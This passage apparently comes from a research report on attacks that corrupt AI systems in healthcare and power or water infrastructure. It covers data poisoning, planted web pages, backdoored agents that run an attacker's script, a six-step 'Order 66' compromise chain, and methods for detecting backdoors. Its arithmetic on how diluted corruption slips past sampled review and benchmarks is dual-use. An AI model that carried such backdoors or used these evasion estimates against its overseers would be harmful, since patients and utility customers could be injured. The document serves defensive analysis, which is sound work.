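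Nurses and doctors accepted half of an AI's wrong recommendations in a pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). The 68 participants, 59 of them nurses, accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones. They gave the wrong ones lower trust scores but often accepted them anyway. They had good reason to be suspicious, because the AI was wrong in 11 of 21 cases and they learned after each case whether it had been right. However, no patient was at risk, and the researchers did not verify that the participants, who came from a paid online panel, were clinicians.

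Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A backdoored assistant could earn trust in much the same way, by answering correctly whenever the trigger is absent.

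In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists were far better at resisting wrong advice. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 85.6% of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10% of the time. A likely reason they differed from the radiologists is that they had already settled on a diagnosis before they got the advice. A clinician who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar drug has no answer of their own beforehand.

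Physicians in *Do as AI say* often failed to reject inaccurate advice, whether they were told it came from an AI or from a person. But a corrupted assistant can give the same bad advice in thousands of clinics, while a human adviser would mislead only a few colleagues.

A warning can help physicians judge an AI's recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus a traffic-light signal showing how three other models rated each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The signal would fail to flag an error if the other models had learned the same false claim.

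### How ordinary errors hide an attack

Assistants already give enough bad medical advice to make a modest attack hard to detect. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; updated July 2026) provides the best measurement. It uses 100 cases, with ten variants of each, based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For every case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient.

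The team tested 20 notable language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Depending on the system, errors that could cause severe harm occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test.

These are not rates of actual injury. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three raters agreed, which lowers the figures, but their automated grader often marked advice as missing when it was implied but not stated, which raises them. A doctor would also normally add to the assistant's plan.

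Suppose an attack spreads its false answers thinly over many subjects and raises a model's rate of severe errors from *p*₁ to *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would have to grade about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

answers from before the attack and as many from after it. For a rise from 2.9% to 3.4%, *n* is about 19,000. For a rise of the same size from 24.6%, it is about 117,000. A less reliable model therefore gives an attacker better cover. An attack on a single question is much easier to detect, but only for a tester who happens to ask that question.

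An attacker could also make the assistant omit information, which is the most common kind of error. If an assistant says "take ibuprofen with food" but leaves out the warning about taking it with warfarin, a reviewer would have little reason to suspect sabotage.

Ordinary errors also reduce the harm that an attack adds. If an assistant already gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, an attack that raises this to *c* adds only *c* − *e* to the chance of a wrong answer. For warfarin and ibuprofen, almost all of the harm would be new, since GPT-4o recommended a dangerous drug combination for only 1% of patients before Yang and colleagues interfered. For an obscure drug, an assistant might already be wrong 30% of the time, and a planted page might raise that to 38%. Corruption often adds the least harm in the subjects that are easiest to corrupt. However, the attacker can choose an error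 that is more dangerous than the assistant's usual mistakes.

### AI that prescribes

If an AI system can issue prescriptions itself, an attacker no longer has to convince a patient of a surprising claim, because the patient has the usual reasons to follow a prescription. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

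A sample is less likely to reveal an attack that corrupts fewer prescriptions. If a fraction *f* of prescriptions are corrupted and the physician checks *s* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one corrupted prescription is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*. With an assumed weekly sample of 20, that chance is 88% if one prescription in ten is corrupted, but only 18% if one in a hundred is. At one in a hundred, four weekly samples would raise it to only 55%. The physician would also have to recognise that the corrupted prescription was wrong.

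The acne pilot could do little damage, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah also allows another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, which is more concerning because a renewal can harm a patient whose other drugs or test results have changed. A pharmacist may still catch a mistake in either programme. As states extend such programmes to riskier drugs, the limits on what the AI can prescribe will probably matter more than occasional review.

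### Four possible attacks

The table gives a judgement of what four kinds of medical attack would require and where each would be most likely to fail.

| Attack | Access needed | Likely effect | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow erosion of vaccine advice | Publishing on a large scale, or control of the system instructions | Slightly lower vaccination rates | Getting the false answer to appear despite many accurate pages |
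| False claim timed to an epidemic | A few web pages | Delayed treatment or use of a harmful remedy, for days or weeks | Keeping the claim in place once reliable pages appear |
| Advice that harms one group | An insider or a corrupted model, or false pages in a language with few medical sources | Few victims, possibly with severe injuries | Reaching the group without anyone else noticing |
| Publicised corruption | One proven false answer, or a believable claim of having planted one | Patients and hospitals give up a useful tool | Turning bad publicity into lasting distrust |

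A small fall in vaccination can matter where coverage is barely high enough to prevent outbreaks. If one person with measles would infect 15 others in a population without immunity, outbreaks can grow once immunity falls below 1 − 1/15, or about 93%. Suppose 29% of parents ask an assistant about a vaccine, it gives the false answer 5% of the time, a third of the parents who get that answer believe it, and a fifth of those who believe it skip the vaccine. Coverage would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. If the attacker controlled the system instructions and the false answer appeared 60% of the time, coverage would fall by about 1.2 points.

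An attacker who controlled the assistant's instructions could also have it argue for false claims. In experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants chatted with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, usually sending only four or five messages. A fresh copy of the model then read the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim. Victims of a real attack would be unlikely to get such a thorough correction. KFF found that people who use AI or social media for health information at least weekly are more likely to endorse false vaccine claims, but people who already doubt vaccines may also be more likely to use those sources.

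An epidemic of a new disease creates a data void just as millions of people start asking questions. The attacker would have to corrupt the pages that assistants retrieve, because corrupting their training data would take too long to affect answers. Doctors would be busy, so fewer people could check an assistant's answer with one. Even in ordinary times, 18% of those who use AI for health information told KFF that a major reason they did so was having no regular doctor or being unable to get an appointment. But health agencies and AI companies would also be watching answers about the disease closely, and reliable pages would soon fill the void.

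To attack one group, an attacker needs the assistant to recognise the group's members, for example by their language or illness. The assistant's manner could matter too. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, people with more education preferred one medical chatbot and people with less preferred another. Several participants felt that a consultation without a prescription had no value, so false advice to take a drug might be easier to accept than correct advice to rest.

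Even if an attacker gave everyone the same false answer, it would mostly injure people who had no doctor to correct it, and poorer users are more likely to be in that position. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent users from households earning under $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those from households earning $180,000 or more.

Publicised corruption does harm by leading people to give up good advice. In Wu and colleagues' cases, doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm 37% of the time, a worse result than for any system they tested. But doctors who lost their assistant would still do something. In the same team's randomised study of 101 physicians, treatment plans were modestly better with AI help than with conventional resources, and patients would lose that modest gain.

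The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was performing within expected bounds. The public seems less easily deterred. The share of US adults who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% to 29% in two years, according to KFF, even though chatbots' false answers were often in the news during that time. A hospital's lawyers might react more strongly to such errors than its patients would.

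### Would an attacker choose this method?

Corrupting medical answers would appeal to a hostile state mainly because it could reach many people. A few assistants serve most of the people who ask AI about health, and a false claim in one widely read source can turn up in the answers of several assistants. The state could also deny involvement, since a false answer looks like an ordinary error. Even if someone traces the answer to a particular page, that page may seem to be the work of a careless blogger or a company selling a remedy.

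However, deniability is a drawback for a state that wants to threaten an enemy, because the enemy needs to know who was responsible. The attacker would also struggle to tell whether the operation was working, because there is no good public record of injuries from AI advice.

The attacker also has little control over who gets hurt. People in many countries use the same assistants, including the attacker's own citizens, soldiers abroad and allies. A state whose population mostly uses domestic assistants runs less risk, and can reduce it further by limiting the attack to one language. But false claims about medicines can spread to other languages, and the state's own developers may train on the same web pages.

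Spreading false medical claims on social media is easier than corrupting an AI assistant. About as many US adults use social media for health advice each month (31%) as use AI (29%), according to KFF, and anyone can post there without getting past a training filter or a search ranking. Social media users may also be less likely to consult a professional. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that 64% of people who use social media for health information often don't follow up with a provider, while 42% of AI users did not. The two survey questions differed, so the figures are not directly comparable.

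Doctors also see social media as the bigger problem. In a Physicians Foundation survey reported in TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026), 48% of physicians called social media the most significant driver of medical misinformation, and only 3% chose AI chatbots. The article's claim that AI "isn't behind" the rise goes too far, since a third of the physicians said AI frequently contributes and another 49% said it sometimes does. Doctors may also underestimate AI's role, because patients who repeat a false claim don't always say where they got it. In the same survey, 28% said government health agencies very often spread misinformation. Such disagreement over official advice would make altered vaccine advice harder to recognise as an attack.

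An attacker who wants many people to believe a medical falsehood would therefore probably do better on social media. An assistant's advantage over social media is that its answers are private. Doctors and journalists can see a false post and respond to it, but a false answer may be visible only to the patient who asked. That makes corruption most useful for harming a small group, which would probably require an insider or a compromised supplier.

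## Corruption of AI used in infrastructure

An attacker might need to mislead only one engineer or one machine to harm a whole city through its power grid or waterworks. However, engineers have always had to plan for human mistakes and broken equipment, and many of the safeguards they built would also stop bad output from an AI system.

Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, generators and traffic signals. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the main official advice on using AI in these systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries. It divides a utility's computers into layers, with sensors and local controllers at the bottom, control rooms in the middle and the business network at the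 top. Small predictive models trained on measurements are typically used in the lower layers, and language models at the top.

### What utilities use AI for

Forecasting is the most established use. Utilities predict demand and weather with deep learning, according to Utility Dive (2026). ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, covers forecasting and systems that give control-room staff real-time recommendations.

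Control-room operators are starting to use language models for advice. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power industry, offers a tool that sorts alarms and answers plain-English questions about them. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) describes a similar assistant from a US national laboratory. It runs on the utility's own computers.

A more advanced system is already in use at California's grid operator, CAISO, which oversees reliability for much of the western United States. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes how the system helps staff review outages, when a company takes a generator or power line out of service. Each night, AI agents check more than 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes. Another agent answers staff questions about procedures, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts without a prompt from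 staff. Human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO, and the account contains no error rates.

There is less public information about coding assistants. Choi's slides mention "Coding by Your Local AI" but don't indicate how many engineers use such tools for control software. CISA notes that some modern controllers use small predictive models to act directly on equipment, balancing loads or keeping a machine in a safe state. Neither CISA nor Khuhro describes a language model that operates switches or pumps by itself.

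Most of the public detail concerns electricity, but CISA's advice also applies to systems that direct road traffic, and telecoms companies face similar choices about automating their networks. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses of AI at utilities. New York's regulators launched an audit of AI at gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities will have to report on their AI twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*).

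The table gives a judgement of how corruption could lead to physical harm in each case. A protective relay measures the current in a line and disconnects the line if the current is dangerous, whatever the control room's software recommends.

| Kind of AI | Path to physical harm | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model | False data lead the operator to prepare too little power or water | Spare capacity, live measurements, other forecasts |
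| Adviser | Staff approve an unsafe action or miss a warning | Physics-based simulations, second reviewers, protective relays |
| Coding assistant | An engineer installs faulty control code or a wrong setting | Code review, tests on spare equipment, physical limits of the machine |
| Agent that can act | The agent sends a harmful command | Limited permissions, human approval, separate networks, protective relays |

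### How false data could mislead a forecast

An attacker who can alter a weather feed doesn't need access to the forecasting model. Suppose a region uses 10,000 megawatts at 30°C and another 200 for each extra degree. A model that has learned this relationship predicts demand *D* at temperature *T* as

*D* = 10,000 + 200(*T* − 30)

If the true temperature will be 33°C but the attacker makes the feed show 30°C, the forecast is 600 megawatts too low, an error of about 6%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

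That error alone probably wouldn't cause a blackout. Grid operators keep power in reserve in case a large power station suddenly fails. An operator with 1,000 megawatts in reserve could cover the missing 600, but would have only 400 left if a power station then failed. Operators also see actual demand rising above the forecast during the day, which gives them time to start more generators. Checking a second weather service would reveal the false reading even earlier.

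Poisoning the model's training data requires different access, because the attacker has to change stored records. If the model averages past days with similar weather, changing the recorded values for a fraction *f* of those days by *δ* shifts the forecast by *fδ*. An attacker who lowers each altered value by 10% would have to alter half of the similar days to lower the forecast by 5%.

That is a lot of records for an ordinary day but very few for an extreme one. If three years of data contain only 20 very hot days, the attacker needs to alter ten of them, or less than 1% of all the days. As with a data void, a model is easiest to mislead where it has little data. Very hot days are also when the grid has the least spare capacity. A real model would learn from other days too, which would weaken the attack, and engineers could check the records against customers' bills.

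CAISO is exploring newer forecasting models and tests them against older methods, according to Khuhro. Such a comparison can reveal a corrupted model, but not false data that the new models and older methods both use.

### Bad advice in the control room

An AI adviser can do damage by leaving out a warning. Suppose two companies plan to take power lines out of service on the same day, and losing both would overload a third line. A corrupted AI system that reviews outage requests might fail to flag the conflict. False data could cause this failure. An instruction hidden in the text of a request might also cause it, although nobody appears to have tested such an attack on a grid system.

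Reviewers might not catch the omission. CAISO's region receives more than 700 new outage requests a day, which take staff around 40 hours to review, or roughly three and a half minutes each. The AI would save reviewers little time if they checked every request as carefully as before, so they will probably concentrate on the requests it flags. That would make a missing flag more dangerous than a false one. In an experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians accepted half of an AI's wrong recommendations.

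A physics-based simulation is a stronger barrier because it doesn't rely on the language model's judgement to calculate whether lines would overload. Khuhro describes a design from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which an AI agent uses such a simulation to check its own recommendation. The check works only if the simulation has correct data and the agent can't skip the check or misreport its result.

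Alarm assistants have a similar weakness. In August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working, and staff did not notice for more than an hour. This contributed to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An ordinary software fault caused the alarm failure, but an attacker who made an alarm assistant leave out critical warnings could put operators in much the same position.

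Even protective relays depend on someone choosing the right settings. If an engineer follows an assistant's advice and sets a relay to tolerate too much current, the mistake may have no effect for months, until a fault occurs and the relay fails to disconnect the line in time. Utilities normally review and test such settings. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous setting in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if the reviewer consults the same assistant, and the tester uses test cases that it wrote, the checks are no longer independent. In the worst case, all three would miss the same one setting in ten.

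### Agents with a planted backdoor

Hu and colleagues have shown that a backdoor planted in pretraining can make an agent run a harmful command. In their experiment, the command would download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time, and so could decide long after training what to use the backdoor for.

The backdoor described earlier survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. With the more effective trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 51.9% of test prompts, and the 4-billion-parameter model did so on 92.7%.

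The rate for a single try is lower. If every prompt had the same chance *q* of setting off the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be 1 − (1 − *q*)³², which equals 0.927 when *q* is about 8%. Some prompts probably worked more often than others, which would make the average chance per try higher, so 8% is roughly the minimum. The attacker needs only one success, though, and a utility's agent might meet the trigger many times a day.

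Ordinary text that would naturally appear on the target organisation's computers was a much more effective trigger than a rare string that the attacker had to get the agent to read. With ordinary text, the attacker would not have to send the agent anything once it was in use, and a filter that removed the text would also disrupt normal work.

None of these agents controlled physical equipment. At a utility, the script would give the attacker access to whatever computer the agent was using, probably one on the business network. The attacker would still have to get from there into the control network. A strictly one-way link, which lets measurements out but no commands in, would block that route.

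Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, leaving open whether an attacker could plant subtler behaviour, such as inserting a different small flaw into each program that a coding agent edits. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier come closer to this by fine-tuning models to write exploitable code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But they directly controlled the fine-tuning, and an outsider publishing on the web would not.

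### How several compromises would have to combine

For a large disaster, many agents would have to turn destructive at about the same time. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calls this "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that makes an army with hidden implants turn on its commanders. It would require all of the following:

- A harmful rule gets into the agents.
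- The rule stays there unnoticed until the attacker needs it.
- Some signal activates it.
- The agents have permission to take the harmful action.
- Something important is within their reach.
- The victims fail to contain the damage and recover.

The attacker also has to reach many agents. A popular model or add-on could already contain the rule when people install it, or the attacker could plant the rule later, for example in a memory that many agents share. Both methods also need a signal that reaches all the agents. Alternatively, the agents could pass the rule or the signal to one another.

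All six conditions are necessary, so a defender who reliably prevents any one of them prevents the disaster. But blocking one way of reaching the agents is not enough, because attackers can use others. For instance, a company that checks every model before installing it must also protect shared memory and keep agents from infecting each other.

Some of these conditions are easier to prevent than others. It is very hard to prove that a model contains no hidden rule, but ordinary software outside the model can block its actions. A chat-only model with a backdoor can only write text, even if it receives the signal. Matsuoka therefore recommends limiting what agents can do and protecting the means of recovery, rather than relying on finding every backdoor.

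As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public record of an attack that met all the conditions. Experiments have demonstrated the separate steps, which makes the scenario technically credible, but they don't show how likely it is. Their success rates come from different systems, so multiplying them would not give a meaningful probability. The paper's figures for how fast a compromise might spread among agents are invented for illustration.

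Part of the scenario nearly happened in July 2025, when an attacker got malicious text into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The text was an instruction for the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources, but it didn't run because the attacker had made a syntax error.

Matsuoka's examples mostly concern files, online accounts and backups. In infrastructure, it should be harder for a hijacked agent to gain control of important equipment, because utilities can keep their control networks separate. But recovery could be much harder, because a large power transformer can take a year or more to replace, while a company can restore a deleted file from a backup.

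### What the agencies recommend

CISA and its partners organise their advice around four principles: understand AI's risks, decide whether the job needs AI, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. Much of this advice would limit damage from both ordinary errors and deliberate corruption.

The agencies want utilities to send data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to that network. They also want a person involved before AI changes anything critical. They advise particular caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. If the AI fails, the utility should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

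Utilities should also keep logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, and test new systems away from live equipment. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or voltage reading. Because a corrupted model inside a widely sold controller could reach many utilities at once, suppliers should disclose what AI their products contain and where the models come from, and utilities should be able to switch AI features off.

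The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". An alarm assistant may be making such decisions even if a person still gives every command, because an operator who reads only the assistant's summary is letting a language model decide which dangers deserve attention.

All of this advice is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that international technical AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial control. They also acknowledge that it is unclear whether current methods of explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial control.

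### How the risk differs from medicine

Far fewer people use AI to run infrastructure than to ask about their health, and an attacker has more barriers to get through. But one successful attack could do far more damage, much faster. In the earlier warfarin example, an attacker who misled an assistant used by 100,000 patients caused about eight serious bleeds over several weeks. If an attack on a grid had a one-in-a-thousand chance of cutting off power to a million people, each attempt would affect 1,000 people on average, but 999 attempts in 1,000 would do nothing.

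The attacker would also find it harder to prepare, because outsiders can't normally question a utility's private assistant to see whether a planted page is working, as anyone can by asking a public chatbot about warfarin. OATI says it builds its system on operational data instead of general web text, which should make false web pages less useful to an attacker. Khuhro notes that some control-room tools can use open-weight models, which a utility can run on its own computers to keep sensitive data away from outside companies. However, a utility that downloads such a model has to trust everyone who has modified it. An insider or a corrupted supplier is therefore a more likely route than mass publication of false pages.

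### Incidents so far

No news report appears to describe anyone causing a physical infrastructure failure by corrupting an AI system, but a utility might not recognise or disclose such a case.

Attackers currently have simpler methods than poisoning a model, and one who can reach a system's controller directly has little reason to spend months on it. In July 2026, hackers attacked water systems in several US states. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities told residents to boil their water, and some took systems offline and switched to manual operation. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes groups linked to Iran as the suspects. Water Online's *From Warning To Reality* connects the attacks to an earlier warning about controllers that anyone can reach over the internet.

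In such attacks, AI may instead have served as a tool for the hackers. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes it as helping them break into utilities. As utilities secure their exposed controllers, corrupting the AI that their staff trust could become more attractive to attackers by comparison.

Manual operation let the water utilities keep working, and it would also help if an AI system turned out to be corrupted. But CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. A utility that wants to keep this fallback has to practise manual operation while the AI is working normally.

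## Detecting a corrupted model

A utility can switch to manual operation and a hospital can withdraw an assistant only after someone notices that the AI is corrupted. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the corruption. Alber and colleagues found that their poisoned medical models scored about the same as clean ones. Such tests average the results of a few questions on each of many subjects, and they would include a backdoor's trigger only by chance.

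### How many answers a tester needs

Suppose a medical test covers 100 topics equally, and a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the questions. An attacker raises that rate to 60% on one topic, such as taking painkillers with blood thinners, and leaves the other 99 alone. The average rises by only half a percentage point, to 10.5%. By the formula used earlier for medical errors, an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the 5% significance level requires

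*n* = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.105 × 0.895) / 0.005² ≈ 58,000

graded answers from the suspect model and as many from a clean one. A tester who already suspected the right topic would need only

*n* = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.50² ≈ 10

from each, or about a dozen, since the formula is slightly optimistic for small samples.

Knowing where to look is the hard part, and reporting results by topic helps. Testing 100 topics separately gives 100 chances of a false alarm, so each topic needs a stricter threshold. That raises the requirement to about 25 answers per topic, or 2,500 per model, still far below 58,000. But each topic has to be narrow enough to isolate the false claim. A thousand common drugs form about 500,000 pairs, so asking a dozen questions about every pair would mean grading six million answers, and even that would not reveal a well-hidden backdoor.

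A broad test may include very few questions about the fact that was corrupted. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. The model then preferred the false answer on all 12 of their questions about the spleen's location. They also gave it MMLU, a widely used exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Only six of those questions mention the spleen and only two concern its location, and the model got both right. Its overall score was 0.2 points below that of a model trained on matching true documents, a difference that could easily be chance.

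### Right answers and wrong decisions

Even asking about the right topic may not be enough, because a model's answer to a direct question is a poor predictor of how it uses the fact in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each altered capital, and trained matched copies on true statements. They then questioned the models directly and had them play a game.

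The game uses a board of eight cities, which the model can't see. A simple program asks the model seven questions, each of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and picks the city that best fits the answers. The program always uses the same rule, so if it picks a different city on the same board, the model must have answered differently. The table shows four of the eight models.

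| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | Games ending in the false capital, true → false training | Games ending in the right capital, true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

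Across all eight, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests, but false training raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Correct picks fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city.

The game's design explains part of this gap. The true and false capitals have different correct answers on four of the seven questions, and the false one normally wins only if the model gives its answer on at least three of those four. However, the gap already appeared on single questions, where the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. The direct tests also closely resembled the training sentences, so they may have exaggerated how thoroughly the models had learned the claims.

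The opposite error, in which a corrupted fact passes a direct check, is more worrying for a tester. With 500 false statements per capital, the two smallest models still preferred the right capital in 15 of 33 cases each, so those facts would have passed. Yet false training switched one model's pick from the right capital to the false one in 63 games, 26 of which involved those facts. For the other model, it was 12 of 18. By comparison, two clean models differed in this way in only about three games in the first case and one or two in the second. In the smaller model, the preference for the right answer had shrunk almost to nothing without reversing. A tester could detect such a shift from the model's probabilities, but not from its answers alone.

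An assistant might therefore correctly say that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together, but miss the pair when reviewing a patient's list of a dozen drugs. Tian and Rizoiu did not test medical decisions, but their results are a good reason for hospitals to test whole tasks as well as single facts.

### When the false story outlives the false number

Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a small model separately on the false posts, corrected versions of them, and neutral text. (The paper's main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but its appendix calls it Qwen2.5-1.5B.) They repeated each training run three times and asked each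 resulting model for 12 short accounts of the fires.

The models trained on the false posts described arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for models trained on corrected posts and 1 for models trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, while others mentioned 13 or 133 arrests. A tester who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts. In a follow-up, models learned the false story from the phrase "arrests for arson" even when the posts gave the correct number, 24.

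With longer training, the models gave the false number less often, but their replies didn't lead to fewer errors. When asked how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires, the models answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training and in 3 of 48 at the end. Wrong decisions based on their replies rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because the models substituted other large numbers. Errors also rose after neutral training, so the false posts can't account for all of the increase. The study covers one false claim and one small model, and the number of arson answers ranged from two to eight out of 12 across training runs.

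Testing a repaired model with direct questions can also be falsely reassuring. In one experiment with capitals, Tian and Rizoiu retrained poisoned models on the true facts until they preferred the right capital at least 96% of the time. Those models then picked the right city in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing and down from 81% to 94% before the repair. Clean models given the same retraining still scored 88.4%. The drop may be specific to this setup, in which false statements had replaced all the true ones. When the researchers had instead added false statements alongside true ones, the repaired models still got 82.7% of games right.

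### Scanning a model for backdoors

People who run a model and have its weights can look for a backdoor without guessing which topic it affects. The malware scanners that Microsoft recommends for model files won't find one, because a backdoor contains no malicious code.

A scanner from Microsoft's researchers takes advantage of the tendency of models to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different settings. The outputs often include pieces of the poisoned training examples. The scanner picks out fragments that keep recurring and scores each one on three signs of a trigger:

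- The model pays little attention to the fragment when it processes the rest of the prompt.
- The fragment makes the output less varied.
- The fragment makes the model's usual answer much less likely.

The scanner then tries the ten best candidate triggers on ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them sharply changes its behaviour. Part of a trigger is often enough to cause the change, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase.

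The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with a backdoor that produced one fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 25%. The 41 models all had the same trigger and response, so the result is stronger evidence that the method works on different models than that it works on different backdoors.

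False alarms would matter a great deal in a large public repository. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models, only about 8% of its alarms will be real. But each alarm comes with a suspected trigger that a person can test.

The method assumes a fixed trigger and a backdoor learned through fine-tuning, and the team tested it only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its last step needs a suitable measure of bad behaviour. The team used a code-security tool to recognise insecure code, and a scan for dangerous drug advice would need a medical equivalent. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the scanner does not work on proprietary models, because outsiders don't have the model files. The companies that own these models could still run it.

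Some backdoored models show very little sign of the backdoor in text they generate freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a Harry Potter backdoor, which was reflected in only one of 512 free outputs. This was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, because it used a single sampling setting and the trigger was an obsessive way of writing rather than a fixed phrase. An attacker could choose that kind of trigger precisely because it is not a fixed phrase.

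In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a tester knows what bad behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In their simplest method, they added each of about 24,000 words or word fragments to test prompts and ranked these additions by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, which is a best case because the researchers had put it on the list. Methods that search for a trigger by repeatedly adjusting a string of text never found it.

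False alarms were common in some of these models. In one, 97% of randomly chosen candidate triggers made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the real trigger did not stand out. Hughes and colleagues removed most of the false alarms by also measuring how strongly each candidate interferes with the weights behind the model's normal behaviour.

The closest match to a false medical belief in this collection is a backdoor triggered by the subject itself. The model gave negative responses about one famous person whenever a prompt concerned them, so there was no added trigger word to find. Hughes and colleagues call this their stealthiest attack because only someone who already suspected the subject would discover it. Average scores on four general tests moved by no more than about 2.5 points, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, moved by up to 10. This kind of attack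 raised the TruthfulQA score, and few buyers would treat a higher score as a warning.

Another approach is to monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. Matsuoka describes simple detectors for predicting when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. They scored above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. They worked without information about the trigger, but may fail on other kinds of model or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade them. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly in two small models, but the researchers already knew the triggers.

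### Checking the training data with SCOUT

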